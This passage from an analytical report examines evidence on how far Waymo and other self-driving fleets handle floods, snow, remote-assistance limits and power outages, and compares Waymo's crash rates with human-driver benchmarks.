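| September 2025 | Phoenix | Cars with passengers stuck in floodwater | Three days |
| December 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area | Flash flood warning | Brief |
| April 20, 2026 | San Antonio | Flood swept an empty car into a creek | At least a month |
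| May 20–21, 2026 | Atlanta | Car stuck on a flooded road | One week |
| May 21, 2026 | Austin, Dallas, Houston | Severe weather and forecasts of more | About a week at most |
| November 18, 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Cars stopped on flooded streets | Rest of the day |
| November 23, 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Forecast of storms and very high tides | No end date announced |

Nashville also lost service during the May storms, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. Reports conflict on how long the San Antonio pause lasted. Clayton expected riders to return in the week of May 10, but TTNews described the service as still paused on May 21. About a week later, Waymo said service had resumed in every city where it had paused.

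In San Francisco, the cars instead made the mistake of stopping. On the morning of November 18, water spouting from manholes flooded two lanes of Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes how a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few passable lanes, which a bystander complained was the shallowest. Across town, a passenger said that his car had pulled over at least ten times during a trip that had already lasted an hour and a half.

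According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in an online registry of incidents, Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused service at around 11 a.m. Waymo had some warning, but it underestimated either the flooding or how its cars would respond to it.

Five days later, the company suspended Bay Area service before a storm arrived, starting at 4 a.m. on Monday, November 23. It cited forecasts of an atmospheric river (a long band of very moist air) and "historic King Tides", the highest tides of the year. Lund (2026) reported in *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* that city officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. Forecasters expected coastal flooding through at least Thursday, but Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, described the pause as indefinite.

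### Driving in too deep and stopping too soon

The San Antonio car drove into water it should have avoided, while the Oak Street car stopped at water that other vehicles could apparently get around. Stopping unnecessarily is much safer for a passenger, but a stopped car can block the traffic behind it, including ambulances.

Engineers can adjust how much water makes a car stop. A lower threshold would have kept the car out of Salado Creek, but it would also make more cars stop at harmless puddles. Better driving ability would reduce both mistakes. A company that reported only how often its cars drove into floods could therefore make a more cautious system look more skilled.

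The incidents don't show that Waymo simply lowered its threshold between April and November, because the recall concerned faster roads and the cars may have stopped readily on slow streets all along. Both mistakes also occurred in the same season. In early May, a Waymo car stalled at water on North Lamar Boulevard in Austin while human drivers in the next lane passed through without difficulty, according to witnesses cited by Traffic Technology Today. Later that month, an Atlanta passenger told a television station that her car hit a second pool of water without slowing as much as she expected, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

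Human drivers misjudge floods too. While Waymo's cars were blocking Oak Street, San Francisco firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded in floodwater elsewhere in the city. A fair comparison would include the human drivers who got stuck as well as those who got through. But several robotaxis running the same software had trouble with the same kind of scene on one day, as at the freeway closures.

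### How a pause changes the evidence

Stopping for a severe storm is often good judgment, and a sensible human driver would also have stayed home if possible on November 23. The pause that day is therefore weak evidence that the cars couldn't drive in the storm. The pauses in San Antonio and Atlanta are stronger evidence of inability, because they followed failures on roads that Waymo had expected its cars to handle.

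Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specializes in automated driving, told Bloomberg in May that pausing was the responsible choice in the short term. In the long term, he said, a robotaxi service has to function in bad weather because the rest of the world does. Nurses still have to get to work in a storm, and people already out have to get home.

Pausing service during storms can also make a robotaxi fleet look safer relative to human drivers than it is. Suppose severe storms account for 2% of the miles people drive in a city, and crashes are three times as frequent per mile in those storms. If the crash rate in other weather is 1, the overall human rate is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3, or 1.04. A fleet that was exactly as safe as people in every condition, but parked during storms, would have a rate of 1, about 4% lower than the human rate. This bias is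 small, and it would be smaller if most people also stayed home during storms.

The loss of evidence about storms is much larger. Waymo reports a safety record of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. If 2% of those miles had been in severe storms, the fleet would have 5.4 million storm miles. If no serious crash of a given kind had occurred in those storm miles, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its rate at about 0.6 per million miles. If the fleet had parked instead of driving 90% of the storm miles, 540,000 would remain, and the bound would be ten times as high. If it had parked through every storm, there would be no bound, although the total would still be close to 270 million miles.

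The remaining storm miles would also be a biased sample, because many would come from the first minutes of a storm, before the company called its cars in, or from storms too mild to trigger a pause.

San Antonio is an extreme case. The service there opened to public riders on February 24 and shut down on April 20. If it stayed shut until at least May 21, as TTNews indicates, it was closed for 31 of its first 86 days. The closure fell in a season of heavy rain, when the operator could have learned the most about floods.

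A company can keep learning during a service pause by sending out cars with staff in them. Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* reported that Waymo was doing "validation testing with trained specialists in the car" during its pause. Smith expected the company to need a lot of supervised or manual driving to collect data on floods. This can improve the software, but it may not show what the car would do alone, because the specialist may take over first and few companies would knowingly send an employee toward deep water.

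### Snow in Denver and Detroit

Denver averages 57 inches of snow a year, and The Colorado Sun described it as one of the first cities where Waymo's cars could operate on snowy roads. Waymo tested its cars there for a full winter before the public launch, with humans in the driver's seat, but that winter was warm and dry. In Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (2026), Waymo said that its system had "years of experience navigating snow" and that data from snowier cities would help the whole fleet.

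If skill at driving in snow is general, data from Michigan should prepare a car for Colorado. Denver's dry season makes the city a better test of that claim, because local practice can explain less of any success there. It also means that Waymo opened service in Denver with less local evidence about snow than it probably wanted.

The Denver launch shows little about winter driving because it took place on September 1, when the streets were clear. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* still treated snow as the open question there. Detroit is further behind. Waymo announced in late 2025 that it would start there with people driving the cars, and the city is not among the fifteen areas with public riders.

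By early December 2026, Waymo had published no safety record for driverless rides in snow. Its 270 million miles came from Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, none of which has regular snowy winters. The tens of thousands of snowy miles it reported in 2025 were test miles, which Waymo did not present as a record of driverless service.

Denver's first winter with riders will add evidence about driving in snow, but only slowly. Suppose the city has 50 cars, each driving 1,000 miles a week, and the streets are snowy on 15 days. If the fleet stayed out on all 15, it would drive about 107,000 miles in snow. Even with no crashes, the upper bound on its crash rate would be 28 per million miles, nearly three times the highest rate Jang estimated for Waymo's older cities.

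The number of snowy days on which Waymo's cars keep running will be more informative than their crash count in the first winter. If they drive through ordinary snowfalls and stop only when the city tells everyone to stay home, that would support the view that they have general driving ability. If they stop whenever snow covers the lane lines, Waymo will have expanded to a snowy city without greatly expanding the snow conditions in which its cars operate.

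### Aurora's trucks in Texas

Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, expanded in a different order, adding driving conditions while keeping to a few fixed freight routes. In the spring of 2025, its first driverless trucks ran between Dallas and Houston by day and in good weather. Aurora added night driving that summer and rain later.

Changing one condition at a time makes it easier to tell what each step tested. When Aurora's trucks began driving at night, the truck and the route stayed the same, so engineers could attribute much of any change in performance to darkness. Waymo's move to Denver, by contrast, changed the streets, the climate and, in some of its test vehicles, the hardware all at once.

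The order also fits the physics. Lidar emits its own light and radar its own radio waves, so both work about as well at night as by day, while rain affects every sensor and the tires' grip. Aurora still had a strong reason to add rain, because the drive from Dallas to Houston takes about four hours, and a company that excludes rain needs a dry forecast for the whole trip before it can send a truck.

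But success on a fixed route is limited evidence of general driving ability. Aurora's engineers can study every bridge and low point along a few hundred miles of highway, and a truck that handles rain there has not had to judge the depth of a flooded city underpass. Aurora's progress is good evidence that a system can learn to handle new conditions on a road it knows, while Waymo has provided evidence that a system can learn new roads when the conditions are familiar. A driverless taxi in a Denver snowstorm would have to handle roads and conditions that are both less familiar.

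## Remote help, route choice and stopping inside the domain

Even on an approved street in good weather, a robotaxi doesn't have to handle every difficulty by itself. It can route around a hard junction, get advice from remote staff, or stop and wait. These options make it harder to tell how much of the fleet's record comes from the software's ability.

### Choosing easier streets

Routing software compares possible paths through the mapped streets and picks the one with the lowest score, which usually depends mostly on travel time. An operator can also raise the score of routes with left turns across oncoming traffic, or close a street to its cars, as Waymo did with roads likely to flood.

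In *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?*, Li and Zardini (2026) treat the choice of streets as a mathematical problem and test their method on Manhattan. Their model includes the length and travel time of each street segment and an estimate of how many people want to travel between each pair of points. To maximize profit, the operator chooses which segments to open to its cars and how to route passengers over them, within a budget for equipping streets and a limit on the fleet's total driving time.

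Risk limits apply to whole routes. Each route *p* has a score *H*(*p*), such as its number of left turns, and the operator may use the route only if *H*(*p*) ≤ *M*, where *M* is the limit for that origin and destination. A score for each street would not be enough, because whether a car turns left depends on which street it came from. A city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and finds the best plan that uses them. It then searches for another permitted route that would improve the plan, and repeats this until it finds none. The algorithm also gives a bound on how far its plan could be from the best possible one.

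Lowering *M* can improve a safety record without improving the driver. Suppose a car has an incident on five of every million left turns across traffic and at one of every million other junctions. A trip with two such turns and eight other junctions has an 18 in a million chance of an incident. If the same car takes a detour with twelve junctions and no left turns, the chance is 12 in a million, a third less.

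Li and Zardini built a planning tool, so their work doesn't show that any company chooses streets this way. Avoiding a maneuver also doesn't prove that a driver can't perform it. UPS, for example, has long planned routes with few left turns for its human drivers, partly to save fuel.

Outsiders are unlikely to notice route avoidance, because a car that never enters a street never requests help or stops there. They could look for it by comparing robotaxis' routes with those of human taxi drivers on the same trips, but some detours would be good for the city. For example, San Francisco's fire and emergency departments want Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area" notices, though the company would not commit to this at a March 2026 hearing, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

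### What a remote assistant sees and does

SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. A remote assistant gives information or advice while the vehicle's own system keeps driving.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven operators how their remote staff work. Aurora's reply, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), compared its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers about things like an unusual road closure. In its reply, Waymo rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's assistants don't watch any particular car and respond only when a car sends a request.

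The request goes to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether the cabin is clean, while others require the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle. The agent answers and returns to the pool. The car checks the advice against what its sensors show, and may reject it or wait before acting on it. In one example, a Waymo car waits before following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds".

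Zoox's assistants can see and hear what the car detects, and can see its planned actions. At Motional, another robotaxi developer, assistants see through the car's outside cameras and sensors but have no view of the cabin. When a Motional car encounters unusual traffic controls near a pickup point, it stops and sends its proposed plan to an assistant, who can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked area.

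The table combines the companies' letters with later answers that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delay is a signal's one-way travel time and excludes the time a person needs to think.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Remote driving | One-way delay, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | No, apart from a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | 150 from US centers, 250 from abroad |
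| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car a short distance | As a last resort, up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | No | 333 at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | No | 300 to the assistant, 80 back |
| May Mobility | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | No | 100 to 140, 500 at worst |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No | 200 |
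| Aurora | Give information or advice | No | Not given |

As of February, Waymo had used its 2 mph tool only in training.

Markey's office considers the longer delays dangerous. It cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving unsafe, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. A quarter of a second matters little to a stopped car waiting for advice. If a child ran into the road, an assistant who takes seconds to answer couldn't help even without the delay. Robotaxis therefore avoid sudden collisions without remote help. Remote staff are more likely to supply slower judgments about what a scene means.

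### When the answer is wrong or doesn't come

A car can reject a remote agent's bad advice only if it detects the mistake. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether it was "a school bus with active signals". According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

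The software had stopped the car in the right place and sent the right question, so the remote agent made the worst mistake. But the software sent the question because it had low confidence in its own answer, which left it little basis for rejecting the agent's. The way ahead was clear, and the car's sensors could confirm that. The agent was in the United States, so this case does not support Markey's concern about the half of Waymo's agents who work in the Philippines.

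Remote assistants also take over much of what a driver does after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a student at low speed in Santa Monica, an assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, the NTSB reported. The student had minor injuries. In Cruise's 2023 crash, by contrast, the software moved the car on its own without detecting that a person was underneath.

The connection can also fail. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe a remote operator guiding a car through a construction site it was not designed to handle. If the connection drops halfway, the car's own software may not be able to stop safely there. In earlier simulations by some of the same researchers, braking in a straight line on a city street was unsafe when another vehicle was following.

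Brettin and colleagues would allow remote operation only where the vehicle can still reach a minimal risk condition (a stable, safe stop) if it loses its connection. That rule would make the service safer, but completed trips through the construction site wouldn't show that the software could drive there alone.

Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact. California counts a "stoppage event" when a driverless car stops for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. On March 1, 2026, a stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin.

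### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. But many of those cars are parked or charging. The fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week, which would take 267,000 hours at an average of 15 miles an hour. About 1,600 cars would then be moving at once, or 23 per assistant.

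Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of about 11,800 hours a week. That is 4% of the hours the cars spend driving, too few for them to be secretly driving the cars.

They are much weaker evidence about who handles the difficult moments. Suppose each car encounters an odd situation every 1,000 miles, which comes to 4,000 a week across the fleet. At two minutes each, assistants would need about 133 hours a week to handle them, roughly 1% of the hours available. A staff far too small to drive the cars could therefore still decide what to do in every odd situation.

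A rising number of cars per assistant is also ambiguous. It could mean that the software needs less help, that assistants have better tools, or that the company keeps fewer people in reserve. With the same staff as in February, the roughly 4,000 cars Waymo had by October would mean 57 per assistant, but the company has probably hired more people since then. Herger noted in September that Waymo was still not disclosing its exact fleet size.

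The rate of requests per mile would be more useful, but all seven companies refused to give it to Markey. Waymo said only that software improvements had "materially reduced" the rate and that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before anyone answers. Even a complete count of requests would therefore overstate how much the cars depend on people.

Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its cars' remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. If requests for all other kinds of help had stayed constant, obstacle requests would have fallen by more than 99%. The shares would also have changed this way if obstacle requests had stayed constant and all others had multiplied. Motional credits better lane changes and avoidance, which makes a fall in obstacle requests the more likely explanation, but the shares alone can't establish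 it.

*DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a November bill that would let the District of Columbia set ratios of remote operators to vehicles. Requiring a minimum number of operators per vehicle makes sense as protection against emergencies, but the ratio would be useless as a measure of driving ability, since every company would have to meet it however well its cars drove.

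### The December 2025 power failure

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) filed a timeline with the California Public Utilities Commission in January.

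| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Cars detect the first dark signals and cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests far exceed the usual volume, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and tries to park its cars or return them to depots |
| Next day | Service resumes except where the power is still out |

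Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff, tow trucks or emergency workers had to move the rest, about 60 cars. KQED and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both reported the number of stops as the number of cars, writing of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

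The delays affected emergency response. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. SFCTA says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Waymo's cars still handled most of the dark signals. They crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Even if every long stop had happened at a different dark signal, about 5,400 crossings would have had no long stop. Waymo also says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. This is quite good evidence that the software could drive through a situation rare at any one junction.

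Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend rides after the requests surged, which partly supports his view. But the software's settings produced the requests, and Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors that the cars' "cautious approach" to dark signals was part of the problem, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

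Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and had not adapted them to a much larger fleet. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. If the cars now cross dark signals just as safely, the software could already do so in December, and the assistants were mostly confirming correct decisions. We could check this if we knew how often an assistant told a car not to go, but Waymo's accounts of the outage don't include that number.

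### Why shared events overwhelm the assistants

A pool of assistants works well when cars need help at unrelated times. Suppose 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, at random. They will make 50 requests a minute on average, and rarely more than 75. A company that can answer 75 a minute will almost never keep a car waiting long.

If a power failure affected 800 of those cars, and each sent another request five minutes after its last answer, total demand would rise to nearly 200 requests a minute. After ten minutes, roughly 500 cars would be waiting. The queue would level off near 600, but only because waiting cars don't send new requests.

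Stopped cars also make driving harder for the others. A writer for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some robotaxis in pictures of the outage were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is hard for assistants who handle each car's request separately.

The published figures don't fully explain the backlog. Seven thousand crossings over 11 hours is fewer than 11 a minute. If each had produced one request that took a minute to answer, 11 assistants could have kept up on average. Perhaps the requests were concentrated around 5 p.m., cars sent several requests at the same junction, or few of the assistants on duty had the right certification. Each cause would need a different remedy, so hiring more people might not prevent another backlog.

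A power outage can also cut cars off from remote help. Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, and warned that hundreds of frozen cars could block roads after an earthquake or fire. A power failure puts less strain on human drivers' judgment because each car has its own driver, whereas a fleet that shares 70 assistants has to rely on its software when many cars need help at once.

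California has since tightened one requirement, so that from July 2026 operators must staff a phone line that connects emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds. That month, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reported that traffic jams on July 4 had added to public concern about self-driving cars in the city.

### How much of the ability belongs to people

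Asking for help is often a sign of good judgment. A new driver who stops and asks a police officer which lane is open is driving better than one who guesses. The Waymo car that was swept into a creek in San Antonio had detected water that might be too deep and drove on anyway, so stopping to ask for help could have saved it. A system that reliably detects when it is uncertain has learned a skill that should be useful in new places.

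Markey's office takes the opposite view, that frequent help undermines the companies' claims of autonomy. That conclusion is too strong if most requests are redundant checks. A company could quickly reduce its request rate by making its cars less cautious, which would make them drive worse but appear more autonomous.

The office is right about the cases in which the car would have stayed stuck or done the wrong thing without a person's answer. In those cases, the person supplied an ability the software lacked, even if the software did all the steering. Such cases may be a tiny share of all miles but a large share of the rare situations that matter for general driving ability. The software may later gain some of that ability, since Motional says it can train its software on plans that people have reviewed.

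Companies could measure the human contribution by recording what the software would have done just before each answer arrived and counting how often the answer changed it. Markey asked for a similar measure, the proportion of sessions in which human input altered the car's driving plan. Waymo, Tesla and the other five companies did not provide it.

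## Crash rates compared with human drivers on the same roads

The best evidence for Waymo's driving ability is its crash record. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance on surface streets there would have been in more than five times as many crashes with injuries. The record reflects the whole service, including its remote assistants, so it measures the software's ability only indirectly.

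| Area | Miles, millions | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 77% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 84% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 77% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 90% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 92% |
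| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate. By these estimates, the human rate is more than three times as high on the San Francisco streets as on the Phoenix streets, while Waymo's is only about 20% higher. We would expect this from a driver whose skills carry over between cities, although some of the variation in the human figures may come from how police record crashes and how Waymo adjusts the figures.

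### From crash counts to a percentage

The overall injury figure comes from four steps:

1. Waymo's cars were in 183 crashes with a reported injury. Dividing by 271.3 million miles gives 0.67 per million.
2. The human benchmark is 3.77 per million miles. Over the same distance, that would be about 1,024 crashes.
3. The difference is 841 crashes.
4. Dividing 841 by 1,024 gives a reduction of 82%.

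Chance alone could move the count of 183 by a few dozen. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%.

Serious crashes are much rarer, so the estimate is less precise. Waymo's figures imply three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. That is a 95% reduction, with an interval of roughly 85% to 99%. Like all of Waymo's comparisons, this one includes crashes that other drivers caused.

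### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports NHTSA requires under the agency's Standing General Order. The human crash rate comes from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven, limited to passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates.

Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers have to be measured in the same unit. A collision between two human-driven cars is one crash but involves two drivers. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Each robotaxi in a crash counts once against its own fleet's miles, so the fleet's rate should be compared with the human rate for crashed vehicles. Using the human rate for crashes instead would make robotaxis look nearly twice as dangerous, relative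 to human drivers, as they are.

People also leave many crashes unreported, whereas operators must report even minor ones. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate, in effect dividing it by 0.68. It does not make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

The last adjustment accounts for where in a city the cars drive. Waymo divides the city into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of its own miles driven there. If its cars drive mainly downtown, the benchmark reflects mainly downtown driving. Waymo (2025) reports that, in data through July 2024, this adjustment raised the human benchmark by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes.

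These choices favor Waymo, but the gap remains without them. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. Removing the location adjustment as well would leave a reduction of about 66%, if that adjustment is still about 29%.

The adjustments are reasonable. Waymo's customers tend to travel in dense areas, so a comparison with quiet suburbs would be unfair to Waymo. But a national estimate of unreported crashes may not fit each city, and a confidence interval for it is hard to calculate. The airbag comparison avoids these problems and gives almost the same overall result.

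### Driving at night

Even when compared with human drivers on the same streets, a fleet could look safe because it runs at easy hours. Waymo's regular benchmark can't rule this out because the state mileage data it uses are annual averages. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used hourly traffic data from the company Inrix to address this. They compared 127 million driverless miles through September 2025 with human driving in the same four counties, which contain Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

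Human drivers' crash rates were highest between midnight and 4 a.m., when they were 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends, depending on county and crash severity. Waymo does four times as large a share of its driving overnight as people do, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). These hours therefore make its record look worse.

Scanlon and colleagues calculated that people who drove at the same places and times as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population. Against that benchmark, the results were:

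| Outcome | Difference from human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | −82% | −77% to −88% |
| Airbag deployment | −86% | −80% to −93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | −90% | −78% to −100% |

Waymo's fleet had significantly lower rates of injury and airbag-deployment crashes than human drivers in every time window. This is the most direct published test of whether Waymo avoids difficult hours, and it provides clear evidence that it does not.

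Night driving is less clear evidence of exceptional skill. Some human drivers are drunk or exhausted late at night, which raises the average human crash rate far above that of a sober person on the same street. The study estimates that Waymo avoided 359 injury crashes, just over half of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. A robotaxi is never drunk or tired, so it has a large advantage in those hours even if its driving is only ordinary. But it also has to share the road with people who are, and the other avoided crashes were between 4 a.m. and 8 p.m.

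### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the area, including people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis make its streets safer. Someone who wants to know how well the software drives might prefer to compare it with an alert, sober driver.

Nobody has reliable local figures for how many miles people drive drunk, so the crash rate of unimpaired drivers is hard to calculate. If, for illustration, impaired drivers covered 5% of the miles and had 40% of the injury crashes, the rate for everyone else would be 63% of the human average. Waymo's injury crash rate would then be about 72% lower than that of unimpaired drivers, compared with 82% lower than the average for all human drivers.

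Vehicle age matters less. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability insurance claims over 25.3 million miles in four cities. Jang reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with recent cars that had modern driver-assistance features, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims. These figures imply that the newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, a difference far too small to explain Waymo's record.

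Claims data also help show who was at fault. Someone who sues or files a liability claim is alleging that the other driver was responsible, so a robotaxi rear-ended at a red light usually wouldn't count against its operator. The reductions in claims are at least as large as those in injury crashes, which suggests that Waymo's cars cause few crashes.

Robotaxis can also be compared with professional drivers, but public data on them are scarce. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares early driverless service in San Francisco with human ride-hail driving. Uber's drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles and Waymo had 14.1. The Waymo rate is based on only about a million miles, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

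Cruise had 58.6 crashes per million miles under its pilot permit and 63.9 under its deployment permit, roughly four times Waymo's rate. Its first paid driverless service ran only late at night and at no more than 30 miles an hour, so a narrow domain evidently did not guarantee a low crash rate. Cruise had driven less than a million miles, and many of the crashes were probably minor, but the gap is large enough to be informative. If easy conditions were the main reason for Waymo's record, Cruise's crash rate should have been closer to Waymo's.

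### Outside checks

Waymo's own researchers wrote most of the studies behind its figures. They publish in peer-reviewed journals and release the crash identifiers, mileage and benchmark data so that others can repeat the calculations. In 2024, after outside readers Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse pointed out problems, Waymo began counting crashes with alleged injuries of unknown severity, which it had previously left out.

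The most useful independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. IIHS researchers reviewed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 relevant crashes, from all companies, met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the crashes that met it, in about 50 million miles.

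Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes that people would report per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Deciding which crashes people would report takes judgment, but the researchers would have had to miss about 140 of them for Waymo's rate to equal the human one. Injury crashes were 81% lower, almost identical to Waymo's own figure.

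The results by city were less consistent. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little by then. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. Much of the gap between the two San Francisco figures is probably because IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property. Waymo notes that many of these are missing from California police records, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are. But missing records can't fully explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco, because Los Angeles has the same state records and a much larger reduction. Waymo's cars may have been good at avoiding serious crashes in San Francisco and only moderately good at avoiding minor ones.

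IIHS did its own analysis, but it relied on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied. Federal rules don't require companies to disclose their miles, and Waymo is the only large operator that volunteers them. IIHS therefore couldn't calculate crash rates for Zoox or Cruise, so this evidence applies only to Waymo. California's April 2026 rules will help because, according to the California State Assembly paper, they require operators to report total miles even after deployment.

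*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the share of crashes that each type makes up, which doesn't require the missing mileage. It covers driverless operation by every company that filed federal reports from 2021 to 2024. The shares can't show whether any fleet crashes less than people do. But if a company's cars are especially good at avoiding one type of crash, that type should make up a smaller share of their crashes. Intersection and single-vehicle crashes do make up smaller shares, which is consistent with Waymo's findings and doesn't depend on its mileage.

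Trips without riders can't account for much of the reduction in injuries. They must lower Waymo's injury rate somewhat, because an empty car has fewer people to injure and nearly half of Waymo's miles in California have no rider aboard. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

### The crashes that remain

Waymo sorts crashes by type, which shows where its advantage comes from. The table gives injury crashes through June 2026 for the main types.

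| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing paths at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Almost half of the injury crashes avoided were at intersections. Avoiding left turns may help, but it seems very unlikely to explain a 96% reduction in these crashes. To achieve that through route choice alone, Waymo's cars would have had to avoid nearly all of the danger at intersections, including other drivers who run red lights, while working as taxis in the middle of San Francisco.

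Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of those that remain. A car has less control over being hit from behind than over hitting someone else, so a smaller reduction is unsurprising. But a robotaxi that stops abruptly for no good reason can cause a crash for which the driver behind is legally at fault. NHTSA investigated Cruise in 2023 over inappropriate hard braking that had led to rear-end collisions, and closed the case after a software recall. Waymo's summary does not separate the crashes in which its car was hit from those in which it hit another vehicle.

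### Can avoidance explain the record?

The benchmark includes only driving on surface streets in the areas Waymo serves, which removes much of the benefit of an easy domain. It does not adjust for weather, though, and cars that stay parked during storms avoid some dangerous miles. A car can also choose quieter streets or easier turns within a half-mile cell.

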